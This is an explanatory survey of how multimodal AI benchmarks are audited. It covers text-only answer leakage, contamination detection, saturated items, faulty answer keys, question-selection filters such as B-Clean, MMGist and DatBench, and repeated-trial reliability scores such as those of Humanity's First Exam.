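ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. In the Mirage study, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier vision-language model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations for its answers, some of which the researchers found indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

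Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test items. The questions and options must contain patterns that point to the right answer. Because a small model can win on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray, the benchmark is a poor basis for claims about how well models read X-rays.

The comparison provides much less evidence about the frontier models and radiologists that scored lower. The small model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, while the radiologists presumably had no chance to learn the patterns in those questions. The result also doesn't show that the frontier models used those patterns, since the researchers had not trained them to. The earlier test in which a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B picked answers from the options alone has the same limit.

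### Removing the questions that leak

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean, which works on an existing benchmark:

1. Each model in the comparison answers all the questions without images.
2. The researchers remove every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. As an optional step, they train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and also remove whatever it can answer.
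4. The models answer the remaining questions with images.

*DatBench* and *MMGist* also filter out questions that models can answer from the text alone. B-Clean's questions depend on which models are being compared, so the researchers warn against comparing its scores with those of other models.

Without its optional step, B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark in the table above: 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA. Guessing accounts for much of that. By the *DatBench* formula, if three models guessed at random, at least one would correctly answer 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option ones. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a benchmark that had no answer leakage. MMStar's rule is less strict because it allows up to two of eight models to answer correctly. It would keep about 68% of four-option questions if all eight models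 guessed.

The method also discards good evidence about individual models. With images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly, but only about 37 of those remained after the cleaning. It therefore answered about 604 of the removed questions correctly with images, compared with 456 without them. The cleaning removed at least 148 questions that GPT-5.1 needed the image to answer, because another model had answered them without it.

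Scores on the cleaned sets are hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. The cleaning keeps only the questions that all three models answered wrong without the image. When a model can't determine the answer from the image, it is likely to repeat its text-only answer, which is always wrong on these questions. The drop therefore reflects both the removal of questions that were easy to answer without the image and the selection of questions that are unusually misleading for these three models.

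GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that image-free answers had distorted the original rankings. After cleaning, the two models were 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro, with 428 questions left, and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM, with 514 left. Differences of that size could easily be chance. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

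### Separating knowledge from patterns in the test

A text-only score doesn't show whether the model knew the answers or picked up regularities in the questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate the two by measuring how much a text-only model improves when it trains on the benchmark itself. They split the questions into five parts, train the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test part once. Any improvement over the same model without this training has to come from patterns that the questions share.

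| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (indoor space, video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth, position) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large changes generate their questions from templates, and the patterns are easy to find. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42.

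Models can learn such patterns without contamination, because training questions made with the same templates share them. After Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions about other rooms, its VSI-Bench score rose 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it. A developer who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model had become much better at judging space.

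MMMU is the opposite case. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from training on its text, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score mostly to knowledge from pretraining. Memorised test items could also explain it, and the Qwen2-7B experiment cannot rule this out because it doesn't show whether GPT-4o had already seen the questions.

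They also tested whether removing the predictable questions helps and, unlike Asadi and colleagues, compared this with removing questions at random. Hand-written filters removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. For the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, this widened the gap between the scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number at random left it at 12.4. The gap barely changed for models that had already done badly without the video. On MMMU, removing the questions that the method flagged had no more effect than random removal, as one would expect if models answer without the image by using knowledge rather than patterns in the questions.

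*SuperMemory-VQA* (Alam, Siam and colleagues, 2026) is one of the better examples of a benchmark on which a text-only model scored at about chance. Ten people wore camera glasses for a total of 52.9 hours, and the 4,853 questions are about things they might want to remember, such as where they left an object. Qwen3-8B received only the text of the 1,017 questions about one participant and got 23.8% right, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. Its accuracy on the six types of question ranged from 20.0% to 27.0%.

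General knowledge is of little help here, because it doesn't include where a particular stranger put a pan. But Qwen3-8B is a fairly small model, it answered questions about only one person, and it had no training on the benchmark's text. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2). Training then raised its VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and its MMStar score by 5.4. SuperMemory-VQA could contain similar patterns. Its options include a correct answer, a vague one, a wrong one and "unanswerable", and a trained model might learn to recognise the correct one by how specific it is.

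A benchmark that passes Brown and colleagues' test may still contain shortcuts. A stronger text-only model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, and a test that removes the image can't detect shortcuts that involve it.

### Shuffling the image or the question

Removing an image gives a model an unusual input, and the result can depend on how researchers do it. For MMStar, most models could run without an image, but Gemini Pro Vision and CogVLM needed a plain grey one in its place. *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2026) instead swaps in an image from another question, so the model always receives a normal picture. It also does the reverse, keeping the image and the options but replacing the question.

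They applied this to 23 benchmarks, using a majority vote among three models from the open Cambrian-1 family. The table gives percent accuracy for four of the benchmarks. POPE consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The MMBench figures are for its Chinese version.

| Benchmark | Right image and question | Wrong image | Wrong question | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
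| POPE | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| MMMU | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| AI2D | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| MMBench | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 |

AI2D depends mostly on the text, and a model given a random diagram still answers 61% of the questions correctly. MMBench has the opposite weakness, since models given the wrong question still picked the right option 70% of the time. As with the castles in the Polish benchmark, they could often infer the question from the picture and the options. Trying to make questions depend on the image can therefore produce items that don't depend on the question. Madaan and colleagues found this in several newer benchmarks, including MMStar.

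Only four of the 23 benchmarks seemed to need both inputs: *MME*, POPE, V*Bench and a set of questions about photographs from the COCO collection. Like *MME*'s pairs, POPE's questions about an image have opposite answers, so a model can't answer them all correctly from the image alone or by giving a typical answer. Even for these four benchmarks, overall scores can hide exceptions. With the wrong image, the models scored 4% on COCO counting questions but 54% on COCO questions about the relative position of objects, compared with 32% on the position questions when both inputs were wrong.

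Larger models were no less dependent on text. On MMMU, the Cambrian-1 model with 34 billion parameters scored 49% and the one with 8 billion scored 42%. With the wrong images, they scored 42% and 35%, the same seven-point gap, so the larger model's whole advantage could have come from handling text better. On the four benchmarks used for comparison, Qwen3-VL, released in late 2025, showed the same kinds of dependence as these 2024 models.

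### Detecting contamination

None of these experiments can reliably identify contamination, because a model that has memorised a test item and a model that knows the subject both answer correctly without the picture. To tell them apart, researchers need either the training data or a closer look at how the model responds to the items.

Developers with access to the training data can search it for test items before they train. This is harder for visual questions than for text, as *20/20 Vision Language Models* explains. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) comes from DatologyAI, the company behind *DatBench*. Datasets often reuse the same photograph with different questions, so a search for matching images would throw out legitimate training material. Matching text alone is no better, because a question like "What is the title of this chart?" appears with thousands of unrelated charts. The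 company's procedure therefore removes a training example only if both match:

1. A program converts every image into a numerical vector and measures the similarity between training and test images. An example goes on to the next step if its similarity to any test image is at least 0.95, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.
2. The program joins each test question to its answer and cuts the result into overlapping runs of four words, or three if the text has fewer than ten words.
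3. It calculates the share of those runs that also occur in the training example, and removes the example if the share is 0.8 or more for any test item.

Joining the answer to the question keeps common questions from triggering a match by themselves. Suppose a test item reads "What is the title of this chart? Sales in 2019". Its ten words contain seven four-word sequences, of which four lie entirely within the question. A training example with the same question and a different title would match 4/7, or 57%, and stay below the 80% threshold. This works less well when a long question has a one-word answer, because the question alone can then exceed the threshold, and the image check has to prevent the false match.

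The measure is how much of the test item appears in the training example, not the reverse, because training examples often contain a copied question inside a long worked solution. For benchmarks without useful text, such as object-location tests, the comparison uses only the images, with a threshold of at least 0.995.

The procedure covered 62 evaluations and removed 0.19% of the training examples, most of them for matches with VQAv2 and MathVista. If left in, even this small share could have exposed much of some benchmarks, because benchmarks are tiny compared with the training data. The company acknowledges that the procedure can't remove anything the underlying language model memorised in its earlier training.

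Outsiders usually don't have the training data and have to examine the model instead. Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures*, built a leak test for MERA Multi, a Russian suite of 18 tasks with text, images, audio and video. The test relies on a model's tendency to predict text more easily if it has trained on exactly that text. They simulate a leak by fine-tuning a copy of a model on the test items. They also make slightly altered versions of each item by masking, deleting, doubling or swapping words. They then measure the difference between how well each model, the original and the copy, predicts the unaltered item and the altered ones, given the accompanying image. They train a separate program, the detector, to tell the two models apart from these differences. When applied to another model, the detector estimates the probability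 that a given item was in that model's training data.

The detector's AUC-ROC was 88.7% on images, 88.4% on video and 81.3% on audio. The image figure means that, given a random item the model trained on and a random item it didn't, the detector scores the first higher 88.7% of the time. That is good enough to raise suspicion about a model that does well on many items, but not to prove that any one item leaked. The researchers also created the known leaks themselves, by fine-tuning. A real leak may be a single copy among billions of documents and be much harder to detect.

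*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) takes a similar approach with altered versions of whole items, including the images. It reports that the method detected versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL that had been deliberately contaminated using several training methods. The main tests used 440 images that researchers had checked by hand, so the method, like VQAv2's pairs, needs human work for each benchmark.

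Chervyakov and colleagues also try to prevent leaks. They keep the answers to 11 of the 18 datasets private, forbid training on the data in the licence, and watermark the images to trace unauthorised use. The watermark changed models' scores by less than 5%, and usually by less than 1%. But their detector requires a measure of how well a model predicts each piece of text, which companies don't usually reveal if they offer the model only through a chat window or a limited programming interface.

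## Item-by-item audits for saturation and faulty answer keys

Removing the image exposes questions that models can answer from the text alone. Questions that need the image can still be poor tests if they are so easy that every current model gets them right, or if their reference answers are wrong. To find such questions, researchers run many models on existing benchmarks and examine the results item by item.

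### How saturation hides differences

An item is saturated when nearly all current models solve it. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both solve the same 90. On the other ten, model A gets eight right and model B gets four. Their scores are 98% and 94%, which look almost equal, although B makes three times as many mistakes. On the ten harder questions alone, the scores are 80% and 40%.

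Dropping the 90 easy questions makes the difference easier to notice and the test cheaper to run, but it doesn't make the difference more certain. The comparison still rests on the same ten questions, so A's lead could be luck, and checking that would require more hard questions.

Whole benchmarks can saturate too. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems attainable. Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

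$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Of 60 text-only benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Asking for free answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Keeping the test set private didn't either, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

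The figure of 29 depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who set $n_{\text{eff}}$ to the square root of the number of questions so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate. On a test of 1,600 questions where the best model scores 81% and the fifth best 76%, this gives an index of 0.74, which counts as highly saturated. Using the actual number of questions gives an index of practically zero. When they used the actual number instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same one of five saturation classes.

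### MMGist's three filters

For *MMGist*, released in June 2026, Yuan and colleagues audited 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks and removed more than two thirds of them.

| Step | What it targets | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only filter | Questions that models can answer without the image | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturation filter | Questions that nearly all models answer with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
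| Review by models and people | Wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions, answers that the script can't grade | 1,569 | 7,262 |

In the first step, five fairly cheap models from different companies answered every question eight times without the image. The researchers removed a question if more than half of the 40 answers were right, or more than 80% if it was a yes/no question. Average accuracy without the image was highest on AI2D, at 66.7%, and was 51.2% on MMMU.

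Lucky guesses explain few of these removals. If all 40 answers to a four-option question were independent random guesses, more than half would be right for about one question in 5,700. Even if each model picked one option at random and repeated it eight times, the filter would remove only about 10% of four-option questions, far fewer than Asadi and colleagues' B-Clean removes.

In the second step, 12 models answered with the image, again eight times each, and the researchers removed every question with an average accuracy above 90%. About 11,560 questions in the original pool (49.7%) were above this threshold. The saturation filter removed only 4,954, so the text-only filter must have already removed the other 6,600 or so. About 70% of the questions that the text-only filter removed were therefore also saturated. Much of the saturation may reflect prior knowledge or inference from the text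 rather than visual ability.

The effect varied greatly between benchmarks. The saturation filter removed 74.1% of CountBench's remaining questions but none from ZeroBench, a set of very difficult visual puzzles. After all three steps, 96.0% of ZeroBench was left but only 15.7% of MMMU.

The third step began with five rules for spotting suspicious items. One rule flagged questions that no model ever got right, and another flagged those where more than half of the answers matched each other but not the reference. The rules selected 5,477 of the 8,831 items. Five stronger models then judged each selected item, with access to the image, the reference answer and the earlier replies. They voted, received one another's verdicts and voted again. If at least three reported a fault, human experts checked the item. Because the experts checked only these items, the number of faults the judges missed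 is unknown.

### Thresholds for text-only filters

Joshi and colleagues used a much stricter rule for some datasets, including VQAv2, when they built *DatBench*. They tested 27 small models without images and counted a question as solvable if even one model got it right. By this rule, they report, over 70% of the questions in VQAv2 are solvable without the image. They justify the rule by saying that a model is very unlikely to guess a free-form answer by chance. That doesn't hold for VQAv2's many yes/no questions, where at least one of 27 random guessers would almost certainly be right.

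DatBench set the limit higher for multiple-choice questions, at six of the 27 models for MMBench. If all 27 models guessed at random on a four-option question, an average of 6.75 would be right, so this rule would remove at least half of such questions by luck alone. DatBench started with enough questions to absorb the losses, but the share removed is a poor estimate of how many questions leak their answers.

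In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of chance. Their three models were exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 20.2% of MMStar questions. When the researchers randomly reassigned the text-only results to other questions, the figure was still 17.0%, so only 3.2 points were above what chance would produce. On more than half of the questions where the image made no difference, every model was wrong both with and without it, so these questions were too hard for the models rather than solvable from the text.

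To check whether people agree with such classifications, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, had people label 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, including MMMU. The labels record whether someone can answer from the picture alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. For example, a question asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map highlighting the state. The text or the map alone is enough to identify the state, so the label is "either".

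When questions were classified by comparing models' accuracy with and without each input, the results matched the human labels only 41.5% of the time, while random labels would match 25%. The researchers' own method, which combines models' answers with an estimate of how much information the picture and text each contain, reached 61.3%. Not every mismatch is an error, because a language model's training data may include something that the annotator had to read from the picture. Still, the best method disagreed with people on nearly four questions in ten, so such filters probably misjudge many individual questions even when their totals are roughly right.

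### Questions that no model solves

Of the 23,250 items in the MMGist audit, 695 received no correct answer from any of the 12 models. People confirmed faulty reference answers for only 27.8% of these, or about 193, and the other 500 or so were apparently hard.

Those 193 items are at most 12% of the 1,569 that the third step removed. At least one model had matched the reference answer on each of the others, so checking only the items that every model failed would have missed most of the faults.

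Joshi and colleagues checked only the questions that all 27 models got wrong. They gave GPT-5.2 the reference answers, asked it whether each question was valid, and told it to reject a question when in doubt. It rejected 3% of all the questions, but the rate was 0.7% for VQAv2, 24.3% for MMMU-Pro, and 43.9% and 49.8% for the driving and video-monitoring questions in MME-RealWorld. The abstract of *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* gives a maximum of 42% for certain datasets, but that figure is an average over all the spatial questions.

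The MMMU-Pro figure is probably too high. If 24.3% of the questions had no usable answer, a model that got everything else right and guessed among four options on the rest would score about 82%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81% on the four-option version in Asadi and colleagues' tests. It is unlikely to have been almost perfect on the valid questions, so many of the questions GPT-5.2 rejected are probably answerable.

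### What human reviewers found

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 19 benchmarks in *Information Density Principle for MLLM Benchmarks*. They sampled up to 1,000 questions from each and ran three models on them, including GPT-4o. Five doctoral candidates then examined the difficult questions, defined as those where the models' combined answer was wrong or all three models wavered between the same two options.

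The study reports faults as a share of the difficult questions, which can look alarming. Multiplying that rate by the share of questions that were difficult gives the share of all questions in which the reviewers found a fault.

| Benchmark | Difficult questions | Faulty, among the difficult | Faulty, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld | 66.6% | 48.0% | 32.0% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 39.7% | 64.6% | 25.6% |
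| A-OKVQA | 15.7% | 59.7% | 9.4% |
| MMStar | 54.6% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| POPE | 11.9% | 55.7% | 6.6% |

The figures in the last column are minimums because nobody examined the easier questions. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one in ten POPE questions has a wrong or ambiguous reference answer, which is consistent with the minimum for that benchmark. GPT-5.2 rejected 21% of the questions in the four parts of MME-RealWorld that DatBench includes. People rejected a larger share of MME-RealWorld questions, which makes GPT-5.2's rejections more believable.

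MMStar shows that a benchmark can be difficult for the models and still have relatively few faults. In A-OKVQA, by contrast, most questions are easy and more than half of the difficult ones are faulty, so raising scores further would partly mean learning to reproduce the benchmark's mistakes.

Agreement between models is not a reliable substitute for human review, because models often make the same mistake. In Degtiarev and colleagues' audit, when two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the results between questions. On 134 of MMStar's 1,500 questions, or 8.9%, all the readable answers from the three models agreed on an option other than the reference answer. Because models share errors, the researchers treat these questions only as candidates for human review. The same caution applies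 to the five judges in MMGist, since three votes for "faulty" could come from one shared misunderstanding.

These audits can also contain errors. An earlier version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program sometimes filled in a model's answer from the answer key, which reduced the 134 candidates to 12.

Sometimes the scoring is at fault even though the question and reference answer are sound. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that on ST-VQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, a model judge accepted 28–48% of the answers that the official script had marked wrong. A developer reviewing a model's "errors" to decide what to fix would waste much time on these answers.

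### Selecting questions that separate models

After filtering, Joshi and colleagues selected a small set of questions with high discrimination, meaning questions that strong models tend to get right and weak ones wrong. They used the point-biserial correlation:

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $M_1$ is the average overall score of the models that got the question right, $M_0$ is the average for those that got it wrong, s is the standard deviation of all the overall scores, and p is the share of models that got it right.

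Suppose four models have overall scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70. If only the top two answer a question correctly, the correlation (r) between answering it correctly and overall score is 0.89. If only the best and worst models get it right, r is 0. If only the worst model gets it right, r is −0.77, which suggests a faulty question or a lucky guess. A question that every model answers correctly doesn't distinguish between them.

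In document understanding, the best 40% of questions by this measure provide about 90% of the total discrimination, more than twice as much as a random 40%. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the total is the sum of the r values, so picking the questions with the highest r has to beat picking at random.

The scores of three models on the general questions, which come from VQAv2, MMBench and MMMU-Pro, show what each stage of the process did.

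| Model | Original questions | After cleaning | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.6 | 59.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78.8 | 59.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 59.8 | 63.7 |

Cleaning lowered all three scores by about 19 points and left the models level, so only the selection of questions separated them. The order is plausible, since the 8B model is the largest. But all three were among the 27 models used to choose the questions, and questions that happened to favour the stronger models were more likely to be kept. A fair test of the wider gaps would use models that had no part in the selection.

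### Rankings before and after cleaning

Yuan and colleagues scored 27 models on both the original pool and MMGist. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, the top four models kept their places, and only six models moved by more than one place. The researchers present this agreement as a strength, but it also weakens their case for cleaning, because the original pool ranked the models in nearly the same order even though two thirds of its items were supposedly unfit.

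Joshi and colleagues argue that preserving a ranking is too easy a test. When some models are much stronger than others, almost any set of questions will sort them, and random subsets did so in their own data. For MMGist, a random sample would probably have kept the ranking about as well as the three filters did. Scores on the original pool ranged from 39.7% to 77.3%, and drawing 7,262 questions at random would shift a model's score by only about half a point.

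This explains why a correlation of 0.98 isn't evidence that the filters chose good questions, but it doesn't show that the original ranking was wrong. Models with more knowledge often have better vision too, so a benchmark that partly tests knowledge can still rank them correctly on vision.

*Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* argues the opposite, that questions solvable from one input alone make rankings unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. They mixed each benchmark with an equal number of broken questions, made by swapping images or text between items, and tried to recover the original ranking from small subsets. On SEED-Bench, subsets chosen by their method recovered the ranking almost perfectly from 10% of the original size upward, while random subsets did substantially worse. Bad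 questions can therefore distort a ranking if there are enough of them and the sample is small. But the researchers broke these questions deliberately, and they treated the original benchmark as correct despite any faults it already had.

MMGist's claim to separate models 78% better is based on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean. By the published scores, the standard deviation rose only 20%, from 9.6 to 11.5 points, while the mean fell from 62.0 to 41.7. If every model had simply lost 20.3 points, the coefficient would have risen by 49% even though the gaps between models stayed the same.

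The rankings before and after cleaning agree almost perfectly overall, but cleaning can reorder models with similar scores, so it could affect a choice between them. GPT-5 led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 0.4 points on the original pool and trailed it by 4.3 on MMGist. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 18th place to 22nd.

It also changes which skills appear to need work. Average scores on expert knowledge fell from 72.9% to 40.3%, while those on visual logic fell from 31.1% to 22.5%. A developer using the original pool might have thought expert knowledge was mostly solved.

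The clearest gain is reduced compute. Running Qwen3.5-27B on all 18 original benchmarks took 775 GPU-hours, and MMGist has 69% fewer questions. DatBench's small version runs 13 times faster on average than the original datasets. But a random subset of the same size would save as much compute, so the saving is a better argument for smaller tests in general than for these filters.

### Benchmarks tied to the models that filtered them

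Removing questions because current models answer them correctly lowers the scores even if every removed question was a fair test. Yuan and colleagues interpret the 20-point fall in the average as a sign that weak questions had inflated the original scores, and some inflation is likely. Because of the filtering, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 65% on MMGist describes its performance on questions that were hard for the 2026 panel, not on visual questions in general.

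The filter could also unfairly penalize the models used in it, since it removes questions whose answers those models happen to know, but the results don't show a consistent penalty. Of the five models in the text-only filter, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Mini dropped in the ranking, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept its rank.

A bigger problem is that models keep improving. DatBench's questions separate small models, but a frontier model might solve most of them. To leave room for stronger models, Joshi and colleagues reserved up to 20% of the set for questions that all 27 models failed and GPT-5.2 labeled valid. They expect the questions that separate models today to become trivial, and they propose redoing the selection periodically. Yuan and colleagues also recommend rerunning their filters with newer models.

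Each new edition would then contain different questions, so a developer could compare 2026 and 2027 scores only if the editions shared some items. Removing the easy questions also means the benchmark might not detect when a new model fails at something earlier models could do, such as answering the simple counting questions that MMGist dropped from CountBench.

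## Repeated tests on questions that people find easy

Several benchmarks from late 2026 use questions that people find easy but models often get wrong, to catch simple mistakes that a test without easy questions would miss. Some give credit only if the model answers correctly every time.

The strictest of these tests is Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 models on 544 short prompts, of which 316 include an image and 228 are text only. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model must count the ones in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

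### How Google DeepMind chose its questions

Kelly and colleagues began with posts on X and Reddit about elementary mistakes by new models. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and found that a single question in a broad category such as "visual perception" often tested several skills. After labelling and grouping the pilot prompts, they settled on 23 narrow sub-abilities, including object counting, colour identification and following strict formatting instructions.

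They then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each sub-ability. A seed had to test only one sub-ability, and at least one of five models (two Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5) had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. This removed questions that were already saturated in May and June 2026. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

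This produced 321 seeds, but the finished exam has only 136 families of four prompts, covering 20 of the 23 sub-abilities. Each family has a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The variations are meant to be equally easy, unlike the new questions in the earlier rewording experiment, which were probably harder than the originals.

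Faisal also reports that at least three of four human raters answered each final seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers the same seeds, more than a third of the seeds were answered incorrectly by one of the four raters.

### From one correct answer to sixteen

The exam reports three main scores:

- **Pass@1** is the share of prompts that a model answers correctly on a single try.
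- **Family pass@4** credits the model for solving a family at least once in four tries.
- **Family pass⁴** credits a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, so it needs 16 correct answers out of 16.

Suppose a model tries each of the four prompts in a family four times and gets one answer wrong. It has 15 right answers out of 16, or 94%. It gets full credit under family pass@4 and none under family pass⁴.

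For a single prompt, the effect of repetition is easy to calculate if the tries are independent. When p is the chance of a correct answer on each try, the chances of being right at least once in k tries and of being right every time are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in four tries is practically 100%. The chance that all four are correct is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, and the chance that all 16 answers in a family are correct is 0.97¹⁶, or 61%.

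Faisal reports that the researchers sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. The usual way to estimate a four-try score from six answers is to calculate the share of the 15 possible groups of four that are entirely correct. If one of the six answers is wrong, only five groups are entirely correct, so the prompt scores 33% even though the model answered it correctly 83% of the time.

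The five best models scored 96–98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on pass@1 and 92.4% on family pass⁴. On family pass⁴, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. With only 136 families in the sample, the 95% margin of error on the leading score is roughly four or five points.

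Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. For all 12 models in their main chart, family pass@4 was at least 98.5%, so the gap is within 1.5 points of 100 minus the strict score and adds almost no information to that score.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. The two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Some of this is expected because 58% of the prompts include images. But even if all the other mistakes occurred on text prompts, a model was nearly twice as likely to go wrong on an image prompt as on a text prompt. More reasoning before the answer helped much less with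 visual perception than with text and symbols.

### Why failures are not independent

The leading models did much better on the strict score than independent tries would predict. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of answers right, so it would have scored 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, if its mistakes fell at random across prompts and tries. It scored 92.4%, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in a few families. It got 2.2% of all answers wrong and failed 7.6% of families, so in a failed family it got an average of 29% (2.2/7.6) of the answers wrong, or about four or five of the 16.

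One reason is that some prompts are harder for a model than others. Three imaginary models with the same 97% accuracy show how much this matters.

| How the mistakes are distributed over 100 prompts | Right on one try | Right on all four tries | Right at least once in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 97% chance of success | 97% | 88.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 90 prompts always succeed; 10 have a 70% chance | 97% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
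| 97 prompts always succeed; 3 always fail | 97% | 97% | 97% |

If the tries are independent, the first row gives the lowest possible four-try score for this average. Any difference in accuracy between prompts raises that score. The variations in a family also share whatever made the seed difficult, which concentrates the mistakes further.

A model may also misread an image the same way each time. One picture in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains a speech bubble with the nonsense word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries, and so did three other models. The bubble's jagged shape makes "Grito" a likely word, and asking again doesn't change that.

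People repeat their mistakes too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a test in which people answered the same text problems about cause and effect twice. The odds of missing a problem the second time were 3.84 times as high for people who had missed it the first time, after adjusting for differences between people and between problems.

### Same best-of-three score, different consistency

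Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) shows how many errors a lenient score can leave out. Its 161 tasks involve interpreting scientific images, such as finding the molecular weight of a protein spot in a laboratory gel, so they aren't easy for most people. Each model attempts every task three times, with tools for running code and inspecting the image, and gets credit for a task only if all three answers are right.

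Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved around three quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts. But GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the tasks every time, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved only 45% every time. GPT-6 Astra therefore solved roughly 12% of the tasks only some of the time, compared with about 30% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Best-of-three scores alone would not show this difference in reliability.

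These failures also tend to recur on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the tasks correctly on all three tries and never solved about a quarter of them. If it had the same chance of success on every task, the 63% score would imply 86% accuracy on each try, and it would solve 99.7% of the tasks at least once.

The strict score doesn't separate all the models. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 103 tasks and GPT-6 Astra had 101, a difference that a rerun could easily reverse.

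Longer inspection didn't guarantee a better answer. On the protein task, GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and answered correctly in six steps. Grok 4.7 took 27 steps and viewed the image 20 times, but gave the wrong range, apparently because it measured from the printed label instead of the faint spot.
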